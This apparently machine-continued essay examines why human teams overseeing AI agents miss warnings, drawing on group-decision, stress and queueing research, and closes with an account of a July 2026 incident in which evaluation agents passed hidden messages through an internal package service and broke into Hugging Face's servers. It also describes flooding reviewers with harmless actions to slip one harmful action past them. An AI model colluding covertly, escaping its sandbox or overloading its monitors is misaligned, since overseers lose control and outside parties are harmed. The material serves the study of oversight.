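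If 1% of such alerts are real thefts, and each clue is eight times as likely when the agent is stealing data as when it isn't, someone with one clue should put the chance of theft at about 7%. With two clues the chance is 39%, and with all three it is 84%, provided the clues are independent. If the three people don't talk, each has good reason to close the case.

A vote wouldn't help them, because all three would vote to close. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example about a suspect's guilt. Three people all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Each leans towards guilty, although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. Giving more weight to the more confident votes still produces the wrong answer.

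Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which a group has the facts that favour the best decision, but no member has enough of them to identify it alone.

### Why groups miss what only one person knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the remaining facts were neutral. In 18 groups every member read all the facts, and 83% of those groups chose A.

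In the other 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Together the members knew all eight good points, so they could have shared them with each other. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the instructions had warned everyone that their colleagues might have different information.

Discussion didn't correct the members' first impressions. In one version of the experiment, the scattered facts made B look best to most people, and B's support rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, although most of them had already read those points. They did not remember significantly more of its bad points, which were the new information their colleagues could have given them.

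Stasser and Titus attribute this to two biases. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three members of a team comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one member. All three clues about the AI agent would come up in fewer than 3% of discussions.

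Disagreement did not help the groups, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to, since members who start out divided have a reason to compare evidence. When the scattered facts split support between B and C, 2 of 17 groups chose A, compared with 5 of 21 when the facts favoured B. All seven groups that chose A started with at least two members who preferred it. A single engineer who suspects a breach may therefore have trouble persuading colleagues who have each seen something reassuring.

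Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) later confirmed that the problem is widespread by combining 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was scattered than when everyone had all of it. If that figure is an odds ratio, as is common in such analyses, groups that succeed 80% of the time with full information would succeed about 33% with scattered information.

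Conflicting motives don't seem to be the main cause of poor group decisions. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009) gave all members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but the groups still chose the worse option most of the time. What people believe about the task matters more. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave groups a murder mystery. Of the groups told they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, 67% did, compared with 35% of those told they didn't have enough.

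That result is mildly encouraging for oversight teams, because the question of whether an agent sent data to an outside server has a correct answer. A team lead could present the case as a question to answer rather than a matter of opinion. However, the lead usually doesn't know whether the team has enough evidence to answer it, and telling people that they do could make them too sure of a weak conclusion.

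Engineers on an oversight team can reopen a log during a discussion, which gives them another advantage over the students in the 1985 study, who had to hand back their reading beforehand and work from memory. But the engineers will only reopen the log if someone mentions that it contains something worth seeing.

More discussion doesn't necessarily help a team share information. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better in every type of setting they compared. A University of Missouri–St. Louis summary describes an analysis of the same size in which groups spent most of their time on what members already knew. Groups that talked more tended to share less of what only one or a few members knew. People on a long incident call can therefore spend most of it repeating the alert to one another.

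### Stress and the loss of a shared picture

An oversight team responding to an agent's escape is under pressure that the students choosing a president did not face. Stress makes it harder for team members to pool information because it changes what they pay attention to.

Psychologists have long known that stress narrows attention. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, tested whether it also makes people think less about the team and more about their own part of the work. They found that it does, and that teams whose members kept a team perspective performed better. When they statistically controlled for team perspective, stress had a much weaker effect on performance.

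We would expect that pattern if stress harms teams partly by making people less aware of their teammates. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had changed team perspective directly and seen performance recover. Still, the mechanism is plausible for an oversight team. An engineer absorbed in tracing one suspicious process may do that job well but forget to tell the person deciding whether to pause the training run.

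Ellis (2006), in *System breakdown*, studied 97 teams in a command-and-control simulation and found that acute stress harmed the mental models and transactive memory that teams need to coordinate. Mental models are how members understand the task and one another's roles. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) describes transactive memory as a shared understanding of who knows what and who is responsible for which information. The harm to both helped to explain why the stressed teams performed worse.

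Loss of transactive memory, the team's shared knowledge of who knows what, is especially damaging when a report is incomplete, because a responder who notices a gap needs to know whom to ask. If nobody remembers which colleague set up the evaluation and knows what the agent was allowed to do, the team may spend half an hour working out what that colleague could have told them in one phone call.

Some conditions seem to limit the harm that stress does to team communication. In an earlier dissertation on the same question, Ellis (2003) found that stress had less effect on how well team members coordinated in retrieving information from one another when they already shared information. Stress also had less effect on how they allocated information when negative feedback went to the whole team instead of to one person. A team that reviews a missed alert by criticising whoever closed it may therefore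 handle its next emergency a little worse.

Gonzalez and colleagues propose using AI systems to keep track of expertise and past decisions, so that a stressed responder could look up whom to call. The proposal is untested. They also warn that language models can present outdated information as if it were certain, and an outdated on-call list would send a responder under pressure to the wrong person.

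### Whether threat concentrates authority

In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued that individuals, groups and organisations all become more rigid under threat. They take in less information, and control moves towards the people at the top. They then fall back on familiar responses, which works if the threat is familiar but not if the situation has changed.

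A good reason for authority to move upwards in a crisis is that it gives the decision to the people most committed to the organisation's goals. The danger for an oversight team is that a senior manager may take over and stop listening to the engineers who have read the logs.

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the claim about control in small groups. If the claim were right, stress should make juniors defer more and leaders defer less. The participants were 78 students at a US Navy technical school. Each believed he was working with either a lieutenant, who outranked him, or a seaman, whom he outranked, but the partner was a recording.

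For each of 25 pairs of black-and-white patterns, the student chose the one with more white, saw his partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The patterns were so evenly matched that there was no real basis for choosing, and the partner usually disagreed. Students in the stress condition expected tear gas to enter the room during the task. They also believed that their own final score would count as the team's.

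| Student's position | Gave way to partner without stress | Gave way to partner under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Junior to partner | 43% | 59% |
| Senior to partner | 27% | 41% |

Juniors deferred more under stress, as the thesis predicts, but seniors' deference increased by almost as much. Some earlier studies found that groups under stress accepted more of the leader's suggestions, while Torrance's work with military teams found that leaders also looked for more advice.

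This is good evidence against the idea that leaders automatically stop listening, but it doesn't test whether juniors speak up, and in real teams they often don't. The partner's opinion appeared on every trial, so no junior had to decide whether to offer it. Driskell and Salas cite reports of airline crew members who had valuable information in an emergency and didn't tell the captain. In one simulator study they describe, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer did not take control.

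A leader under stress may therefore be willing to listen while junior staff say nothing. Asking each person directly what they have found would be a better response than telling leaders to keep an open mind. It is unclear whether the result extends to whole organisations, where a director may be three levels away from the engineer who read the log and will see that engineer's opinion only if someone passes it up.

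The evidence for the thesis is mixed. There is good support for the claim that attention narrows under pressure, which the 1999 experiment extended to teams, but it is much less certain that control becomes more concentrated, at least in small groups.

### Talking less and volunteering more

In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) studied how teams adjust when their workload rises. They found that good teams spend less effort on coordinating. Their members anticipate what colleagues will need and send it before anyone asks, which suggests that teams under pressure should not simply communicate more.

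In implicit coordination, team members anticipate what others need instead of waiting to be asked. Butchibabu and colleagues (2016) cite research in which teams that shifted towards implicit coordination under time pressure worked faster than teams that kept coordinating explicitly. Teams that used it more also made fewer errors when the workload was heavy. The second finding is a correlation, and experience could explain it, since experienced teams are presumably better at both anticipating needs and avoiding errors.

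Researchers measure this with the anticipation ratio, which divides the number of a team's communications by the number of its requests for information. If team members ask 10 questions, answer all of them and volunteer another 20 pieces of information, their ratio is 30 to 10, or 3, counting only the messages that convey information. A team that answers every question but volunteers nothing has a ratio of 1.

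A high ratio doesn't always mean a team is well informed. If the same team asked only 5 questions and volunteered 10 pieces of information, its ratio would still be 3, although half as much information would have been shared. The ratio even rises if people stop asking questions because they are too busy or embarrassed. Anyone who uses it to assess an oversight team would also need to check whether the important facts reached the person making the decision.

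Volunteering information works when people know what their colleagues are doing and what they will need next. Ellis's experiment found that stress weakens this knowledge, so the teams that most need to save time may be the least able to save it this way. Volunteering information also depends on the situation being roughly what everyone expects. A network specialist who has handled 20 false alarms with a colleague knows which log entries the colleague wants to see. In an attack unlike any of those alarms, neither of them knows what will matter, and asking a question that seems unnecessary may be the only way to find out.

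### Physicians with an ambiguous patient

Tschan and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory*, observed what teams say when the evidence points towards the wrong answer. They gave 20 groups of physicians a simulated emergency in which the patient was having a severe allergic reaction but had some symptoms that suggested a collapsed lung. Six groups found the right diagnosis by themselves, eight found it with help, and six never found it.

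Members of the successful groups more often reasoned aloud, explaining how the facts did or didn't fit a diagnosis. They also more often addressed everyone present instead of one colleague, which is called "talking to the room" in the study. Groups that considered more information were not significantly more likely to succeed.

On an oversight team, an engineer reasoning aloud might say, "The agent had permission to delete temporary files, but these were backups, so the permission doesn't explain it." A colleague who knows that the permission also covered backups can correct this immediately. If the engineer had said only "this looks bad", the colleague would have nothing specific to correct.

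With only 20 groups, the evidence is suggestive at best. The share that would succeed unaided could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to reason aloud, so it may be that physicians who are close to the right answer find it easier to explain themselves.

The patient's chart contained crucial information, but physicians often read it without reporting what mattered. Their colleagues saw someone reading the chart, heard nothing alarming and concluded that it held nothing important. Tschan and colleagues call this illusory transactive memory. The group believed it had covered the chart because one member had read it, but the others never got the information.

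Silence of this kind is easy to misread because it can mean either that a colleague found nothing or that they haven't checked. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a network log shows a breach and a 60% chance that a colleague has checked it. A colleague who checked the log would notice and report a breach 90% of the time. If the colleague says nothing, the chance of a breach falls to about 10%. If the colleague takes three seconds to say "I've checked the log and found nothing", it falls to about 2%.

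Silence saves time when everyone knows that a colleague has looked and would speak up about a problem, but if they are only assuming this, it can hide the fact that nobody has checked. Team members can quickly prevent this confusion by saying which records they have checked and up to what time. This matters even more when a case passes to the next shift, because the new responder can't see who looked at what.

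Some of the physicians also thought they heard a difference between the patient's lungs, as a collapsed lung would cause, although the simulator produced identical sounds on both sides. They then told their colleagues what they had expected to hear as if they had observed it. A team can share information freely and still go wrong if that information is mistaken.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board were killed. The disaster led the US Navy to fund a six-year research programme on performance under stress. Joan Johnston, one of the researchers behind the 1999 experiment on team perspective, discusses the programme in The Human Behavior Podcast's *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr. Joan Johnston*.

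The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's accounts with data that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded automatically. The airliner took off at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was already exchanging fire with small Iranian boats. Its radar detected the airliner almost immediately, and the ship fired two missiles at about 10:24. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

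| | What crew members reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A military code associated with F-14s | A civilian code only |
| Altitude shortly before firing | About 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |

The mistake over the identification signal came early. According to the inquiry, the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had moved away, and so may have picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The report of an F-14 then spread over the ship's internal voice circuits. People who heard it could not tell that it was based on one brief reading.

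The false altitude reports are harder to explain, because the crew's own consoles showed the correct figures. As the aircraft came closer, the officer responsible for passing on tactical information announced that it was descending, although it had climbed continuously since take-off. The inquiry concluded that stress and an unconscious effort to fit the data to the expected attack may have played a major part. This failure to revise an early explanation also occurs in calmer settings.

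The captain's large display showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, so he relied on people reading numbers from smaller screens to tell him whether it was climbing or descending. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged this. The reports of a descending F-14 continued, and nobody settled the disagreement by reading out successive recorded altitudes.

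In this case, the same fact was available on several consoles, but the crew relied on the spoken version instead. This differs from a hidden profile, in which each person has a true fact that the others lack. The case also shows a weakness in the willingness to listen that Driskell and Salas found in leaders under stress, because a captain who accepts what his crew tells him will make a worse decision if they are wrong.

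Correct reports might not have saved the flight, because the aircraft was heading towards a ship in combat and had not answered repeated radio warnings. But the captain of the USS Sides, a frigate tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat, so it was possible to conclude from the available evidence that it was not attacking.

The inquiry recommended adding altitude to the large display. An oversight team can fairly easily do the equivalent by keeping the live log on a screen everyone on the call can see. If a responder announces that an agent is still copying files, the person deciding whether to stop it can check the newest entries before acting.

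## How overload and early explanations disrupt a team's response

A shared screen helps a team agree about one incident, but responders usually have other alerts waiting. A team that falls behind may reach the important case too late, however well its members share information. Even if it reaches the case in time, it may settle on a plausible explanation and stop investigating.

### Why delays grow before a team reaches its limit

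Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of μ alerts an hour, and λ alerts arrive. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals, the average time between an alert's arrival and its closure, in hours, is

1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who can handle 10 alerts an hour and receives 8 will close them an average of 30 minutes after they arrive. If 9.5 arrive an hour, the average rises to two hours. The delay is four times as long with 19% more alerts, even though the reviewer can still handle all the alerts that arrive over a whole day.

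The delay grows because alerts arrive unevenly. A reviewer can't work ahead during a quiet spell, and one with little spare time will still be working through one rush when the next begins. Some alerts also wait much longer than the average. If the reviewer takes them in order of arrival, 37% stay open for more than 30 minutes when 8 arrive an hour, and 78% do when 9.5 arrive. If all these alerts were critical, OpenAI's planned 30-minute automatic pause would go off for more than a third of them even at 8 an hour.

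The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the reviewer handles one at a time and never abandons any, and that the queue has had time to settle. It also assumes handling times vary a lot, with many short cases and a few very long ones. If every alert took exactly six minutes, the 30-minute average would drop to 18 minutes and the two-hour average to 63 minutes.

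Real alerts probably break the first assumption in a way that makes delays worse. One misbehaving agent can set off dozens of alerts at once, and agents that work together can go wrong at the same time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures such systems could produce. A burst also takes a long time to clear. If 20 extra alerts arrive at once, a reviewer who can handle 10 an hour and normally receives 8 needs about 10 hours to clear the backlog. A reviewer who normally receives 9.5 an hour needs about 40 hours.

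All of this treats the reviewer as someone who works at the same speed with 2 alerts waiting or 40.

### How a backlog can feed itself

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, built a mathematical model of people whose working speed depends on their backlog. They started from the 1977 runway collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A bomb attack at another airport had forced both aircraft to divert there. The KLM crew faced strict limits on their working hours, runways that were narrow for a 747, garbled messages from the control tower, and cloud drifting along the runway. None of these problems was extraordinary, but the crew's grasp of the situation got worse as the problems accumulated. The captain eventually began take-off without clearance while the other aircraft was still on the runway.

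The model covers only interruptions that people already know how to handle. It measures each one by the number of mental steps it takes to resolve, so one difficult problem can count for as much as several easy ones. Interruptions stay pending until somebody resolves them correctly. A crew normally resolves 10 a minute and wants to clear everything within a minute, so

stress = interruptions pending / 10

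With 10 interruptions pending, stress is 1, and the crew can keep up at its normal speed. With 20 pending, stress is 2, and the crew would have to work twice as fast. Moderate stress makes people work faster, which reduces the backlog. Under too much stress, they lose track of what is outstanding, attend to the wrong problems and make mistakes, so they resolve fewer interruptions a minute. The backlog then grows, which adds stress and slows them further.

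A simplified example with invented numbers shows where the change happens. Suppose 10 new alerts arrive each hour, and a reviewer with *x* alerts waiting clears *x*(40 − *x*)/30 an hour.

| Alerts waiting | Cleared an hour | Change in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | Grows by 4.2 an hour |
| 10 | 10 | None |
| 20 | 13.3 | Shrinks by 3.3 an hour |
| 30 | 10 | None |
| 35 | 5.8 | Grows by 4.2 an hour |

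The queue normally settles at 10 alerts. If a burst raises it to 25, the reviewer speeds up and works it back down to 10. Above the tipping point of 30, the reviewer can no longer keep up with new alerts, and every further alert makes them slower. The queue then keeps growing even after conditions return to normal. With 35 alerts waiting, it would grow even if arrivals fell from 10 an hour to 6.

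The busier the reviewer, the smaller the burst of alerts that can start a collapse. If 12 alerts arrive an hour, the queue settles at about 14 and its tipping point is about 26, so a burst of 13 is enough. At 10 an hour, the reviewer could absorb a burst of 19. At 13.3 an hour, the most this reviewer can ever clear, one extra alert is enough to start a collapse.

In Rudolph and Repenning's own simulations, the crew recovered when the arrival rate doubled for one minute. When the rate rose by 120% for one minute, the crew sped up briefly and then collapsed, even though the rate had returned to normal. Rudolph and Repenning also varied the rate at random around the same average. The crew coped throughout with small variations, but when the variations were twice as large, it coped for more than 50 minutes and then collapsed within a few minutes. They ran repeated tests with several sizes of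 variation, and even with the smallest of these, some runs ended in collapse after 78 minutes, while others lasted more than ten days.

Many small interruptions can therefore have the same effect as one large one if they come close enough together. People handling a heavy load also get misleading feedback. Until the tipping point, a little more effort always works, so after an hour of coping they have good reason to think they can cope with more.

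Rudolph and Repenning suggest that the USS Vincennes crew was close to such a point before it shot down the airliner. A forward gun had jammed, the crew had to keep changing voice channels, and some people heard different messages in each ear. This is plausible, but the naval inquiry had an explanation that doesn't require overload, which was that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit. Overload and expectation could easily have acted together.

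The model is a theory built from case studies, and nobody has fitted it to measurements of a real crew. It assumes that performance rises and then falls as stress increases. This pattern, known as the Yerkes-Dodson law, comes from experiments with mice in 1908, and psychologists still dispute it. Rudolph and Repenning argue that the evidence for it is better when people have minutes or hours to act than when stress lasts for weeks. They also assume that people can't safely ignore an interruption, which fits a team trying to contain an escaped agent better than one working through routine alerts, most of which could safely wait a day.

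A more important assumption for oversight is that, in the model, an interruption that somebody handles wrongly stays pending, as when a control tower repeats a message the pilot misheard. An alert that a reviewer wrongly closes disappears from the queue. Rudolph and Repenning propose that a backlog that rises while people first work faster and then slow down is a warning sign of collapse. An overloaded oversight team might never show this sign, because reviewers can keep the backlog short by closing cases they have barely read, and a manager watching only the length of the queue would think the team was doing well.

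### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this second kind of overload, in which the reviewer checks everything but makes more mistakes. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. An AI guard gives each action a risk score and sends actions that score above a threshold to a reviewer.

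The reviewer is simulated with a formula. It catches every dangerous action until it reaches its capacity, and then its catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 100% for the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
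|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse because low-risk actions took attention away from dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding one harmful action with harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of harmless actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 before the chance rose above zero. This comparison assumes that the guard still sends the harmful action for review, which is less certain when the guard is more selective.

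Turan presents this as a modelling result and says that the shape of the fatigue curve is assumed. The simulation had no human reviewers, and its formula doesn't let the simulated reviewer recover during a break. The drop in accuracy may also be much too steep, since accuracy held steady among the sleep-deprived sonar operators described earlier. Turan judged two-thirds of the 125 actions to be dangerous, which is nothing like the traffic that companies monitor. Companies therefore can't use the percentages to decide how many alerts to send their staff. The simulation does show that if accuracy falls steeply enough with the number of reviews, sending people more cases can make a system less safe, even when no queue forms.

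The two models describe different effects of the same shortage of time. Reviewers who are short of time will fall behind if they insist on reading every case properly and will miss more if they insist on keeping up. A real team can move between these two problems from one hour to the next, so measuring only its speed or only its accuracy would give an incomplete picture.

### How acting on an explanation tests it or protects it

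Overload also makes it risky to stop and reconsider. Rudolph and Repenning point out that a crew resolves fewer interruptions while it reconsiders, and near the tipping point this pause could itself cause the collapse. They argue that sticking to established routines may be safer when the problems are numerous but familiar. But applying a routine quickly won't help a team that has misunderstood the problem, because it will apply the wrong one.

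*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) analysed how 39 trainee anaesthetists dealt with a simulated emergency. The patient, a 29-year-old woman who needed her appendix removed, had falling blood oxygen. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could have explained this, but there was evidence against each. The real cause was mucus partly blocking her breathing tube.

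Most of the doctors failed. Two stalled, hardly forming an explanation or acting on one. Eleven fixated on a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Seventeen, the largest group, moved from one diagnosis to another without testing any thoroughly. Nine worked adaptively, following up several possible diagnoses far enough to rule some out.

| Pattern | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Different treatment steps tried for a diagnosis | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | Solved the problem |
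|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Wandering | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7 |

In an operating theatre, many treatments are also tests. If a doctor treats a patient for asthma and the patient's oxygen keeps falling, that is evidence against asthma. If a doctor can pass something down the breathing tube, the tube probably isn't blocked. Doctors who worked through several steps therefore kept getting evidence that could prove them wrong. The fixated doctors tended to repeat one step, which produced little new evidence. The wandering doctors switched diagnoses before they had enough evidence to judge the last one, so they could consider the right diagnosis and still abandon it.

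The wandering doctors considered more possibilities than anybody else, which is the usual advice against fixation, but none of them solved the problem. In her thesis on these doctors, *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph attributes the failures to limits in reflection and communication rather than to weak technical knowledge.

Repeating a check can also make people overconfident. Suppose a responder is 80% sure that an agent's activity is harmless. A log check would come back clean 95% of the time if the activity is harmless and 20% of the time if it isn't. After one clean result, the responder should be 95% sure. Reading the same log again adds no new evidence, but a responder who counts the second reading as new evidence would become 99% sure.

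Morrison and colleagues built a computer model in which a problem-solver pays less attention to new evidence the more they believe an explanation. The first three explanations were wrong and the fourth was right. When belief had a strong effect on attention, the problem-solver never got past the first explanation. When it had a weak effect, they rejected all four, including the right one. A moderate effect gave them time to test each explanation, reject the wrong ones and keep the right one. Acting faster also helped some problem-solvers who would otherwise have rejected the right explanation, because evidence arrived before they lost interest in it. Some stubbornness is therefore useful, as long as the person uses the time to run tests.

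This evidence has clear limits. The researchers grouped the doctors partly by their behaviour, so some of the differences in the table follow from how the groups were defined. They designed the model to reproduce the four patterns, and acknowledge that fixation could arise in other ways, for example if people are slow to think of alternatives. The doctors were diagnosing a single problem, and their work resembles that of engineers only in the kind of evidence involved.

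Responders to AI alerts can change the evidence when they act. Suppose a monitor flags an agent for connecting to an unfamiliar server, and the responder thinks the agent is downloading a software package. Looking up the address in a list of known package servers tests this explanation. Adding the address to the monitor's list of approved destinations assumes the explanation is correct and prevents later alerts that might contradict it. Shutting the agent down stops the immediate harm but may erase the data that would have shown what it was sending. Pausing the agent and preserving its state could stop the harm and keep the evidence.

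Reconsidering an explanation doesn't always take long. Rudolph and Repenning describe preliminary observations of medical trainees who had to list four or five symptoms and possible causes aloud and ask colleagues for suggestions. This often pointed them to a better solution in less than two minutes. Teams can take two minutes to do this in most AI incidents, though perhaps not while an agent is deleting a database.

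### What better teams did when something unexpected happened

When one person fixates on an early explanation, a colleague may notice that it is wrong. In *More and Less Effective Updating*, Christianson (2019) studied whether teams revise their explanations better than a fixated individual does, by filming 19 teams of emergency department staff in a simulation. Each team was treating a patient when a piece of equipment turned out to be broken, and had to work out what was wrong with it while still caring for the patient.

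The more effective teams noticed signs of trouble quickly, checked them with one another and watched how they changed. They then came up with an explanation and soon tested it. The less effective teams overlooked or misread the signs, or noticed them but put off investigating. Patient care often distracted them before they had tested an explanation.

Caring for the patient was the teams' job, so it would be unfair to call this carelessness. Christianson argues that teams have to balance revising their explanation with the work already under way. A responder busy revoking an agent's passwords might likewise notice that a log has stopped updating and plan to look into it afterwards. If the log feed has failed, the responder may be relying on a broken feed to confirm that the agent has stopped. The study observed teams without assigning them a method, so the better teams may have had more experience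 or skill to begin with.

In *Effects of Adaptive Behaviors and Shared Mental Models on Control Crew Performance*, Waller, Gupta and Giambatista (2004) observed 14 established nuclear control room crews in their own working environment during monitoring, routine work and unexpected situations. They compared two ideas from earlier research, some of which suggested that good crews stand out by adapting during a crisis and some that they use quiet periods to prepare. A company that tests its oversight team only in emergencies can't tell whether good responders adapted well or had prepared better beforehand.

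In *The Benefits of Flexible Team Interaction During Crises*, Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009) recorded 61 licensed operators in 14 crews during the first 15 minutes of a simulated emergency, in an exact replica of the crews' own control room. Software then searched the recordings for recurring sequences of speech and action. The better crews had fewer of these patterns, and the patterns they had were shorter, involved fewer people and had less back and forth.

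The crews also differed in how they used the written emergency procedure. Weaker crews took in information passively and let the procedure determine how they understood the event. Stronger crews used it as a tool and talked to one another in ways it didn't prescribe. The advice to follow routines when overloaded still applies to a flood of familiar problems, which a procedure can help people get through quickly, but people can't rely on a procedure to find out that they are following the wrong one.

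With only 14 crews, the result for the number of patterns could well be chance (p = 0.08), and all the operators were men from one plant. Aircrews showed a partly different result. In *Setting the Tone*, Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012) found that effective crews had more back-and-forth exchanges between the two pilots than less effective ones, but the number of patterns did not differ significantly. Two pilots who have just met may need to talk more than an established crew that trains together.

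The better nuclear crews were also more directive and included fewer people in each exchange. An oversight team should be cautious about copying this. Control-room operators share a room and instruments, so someone left out of a conversation can often still see what is happening, but the person left out on an oversight team may be the only one who has read the network log. Stachowski and colleagues call for training that teaches crews to communicate briefly without reducing their shared knowledge.

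### How exceptions become normal

Fixation happens within a single incident, but a team can also become attached to an explanation over months. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The cause was a failed seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, which the design wasn't supposed to allow. They investigated, concluded that the remaining safety margin was adequate, and approved further flights. Each safe return seemed to support that conclusion, and they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules, but their idea of acceptable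 damage gradually changed.

Overload may have contributed, because an anomaly with an accepted explanation is easy to close when staff have many other issues to settle. Rudolph and Repenning note that the seals were one of many unresolved risk issues that staff had to settle in limited time.

The same thing could happen to an oversight team whose monitor drops out for a few minutes on most shifts. The first time, somebody investigates and finds a harmless cause. By the thirtieth, staff describe the gap as normal in the handover note, and nobody checks what the agents did during it. Thirty harmless gaps would be only weak evidence that the next one is safe. If each gap had a 9% chance of hiding something serious, there would still be about a 6% chance that all 30 were harmless. And because nobody checked most of the gaps, the team doesn't know that they were.

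Teams also neglect warnings for other reasons. Drawing on cases including the loss of the shuttle Columbia and the collapse of Barings Bank, Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, distinguishes risk denial from blind spots and from obstacles in an organisation's structure. FirstEnergy's operators had a blind spot in the 2003 blackout because their screens didn't show the failed lines. Normalisation is closer to risk denial, but with normalisation people have usually examined the warning at some point and believe they dealt with it.

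Critics of this kind of diagnosis say hindsight can distort it. Anyone who studies Challenger already knows which of the many anomalies was fatal, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Suppose engineers accept 200 anomalies after examining them, and one later causes a disaster. Investigators will find a long record of people tolerating that one. They would find much the same record for the other 199, but they have no reason to look. The record alone therefore can't show that the engineers judged badly. To address this problem, Vaughan tried to reconstruct what the engineers knew at the time, when many of the warnings looked weak or routine.

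The objection is strong against blaming people, but weaker against the idea that standards drift. Oversight teams do have to learn which alerts are harmless, since nearly all of them are, but they need a reason beyond the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far. A team can check this before any disaster happens by comparing the reasons reviewers gave for closing the same type of alert in January and in June. If reviewers described a check of the logs in January but wrote only "known issue" in June, the standard has changed, whether or not any of those alerts was real.

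## How OpenAI staff handled warning signs before and after the July 2026 breach

Reviewers' written reasons for letting something pass would also help explain the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the warnings and lists most of what staff did about them, but gives almost none of the staff's reasons.

The agents behind the breach were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran internally. In May, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, although they were supposed to work separately. OpenAI calls this collection of notes a message board.

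### What staff knew at each decision

| Date (2026) | What staff knew | Who knew it | What they decided | What OpenAI leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI reports no decision | Which team it was and whom it told |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other machines | Responders on call | They advised that the run need not stop | Their reasons, and who received the advice |
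| 5–6 July | Artifactory had an unauthorised user and signs of administrator-level control | Incident responders, though their leaders did not know about the message board | They took Artifactory offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it | Why the leaders had not heard what staff saw in May and June |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses had fixes | Unclear | Staff restarted the evaluations | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence |
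| 11–13 July | Nothing about the breach, which was under way | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None | Whether any alert sounded |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | Anyone who read its announcement | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | What else the two companies discussed |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity in Artifactory came from ExploitGym | Incident responders | They began stopping the evaluations | When a person first opened the alert |
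| 20 July | Files the agents had stored outside OpenAI contained Hugging Face credentials | Responders, then Hugging Face | They told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym | Whether anyone could have made the link sooner |

### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI is vague about when staff first noticed the agents' behaviour. Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and the technical report places the team's observation "around the same time". OpenAI's accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), puts it in late May.

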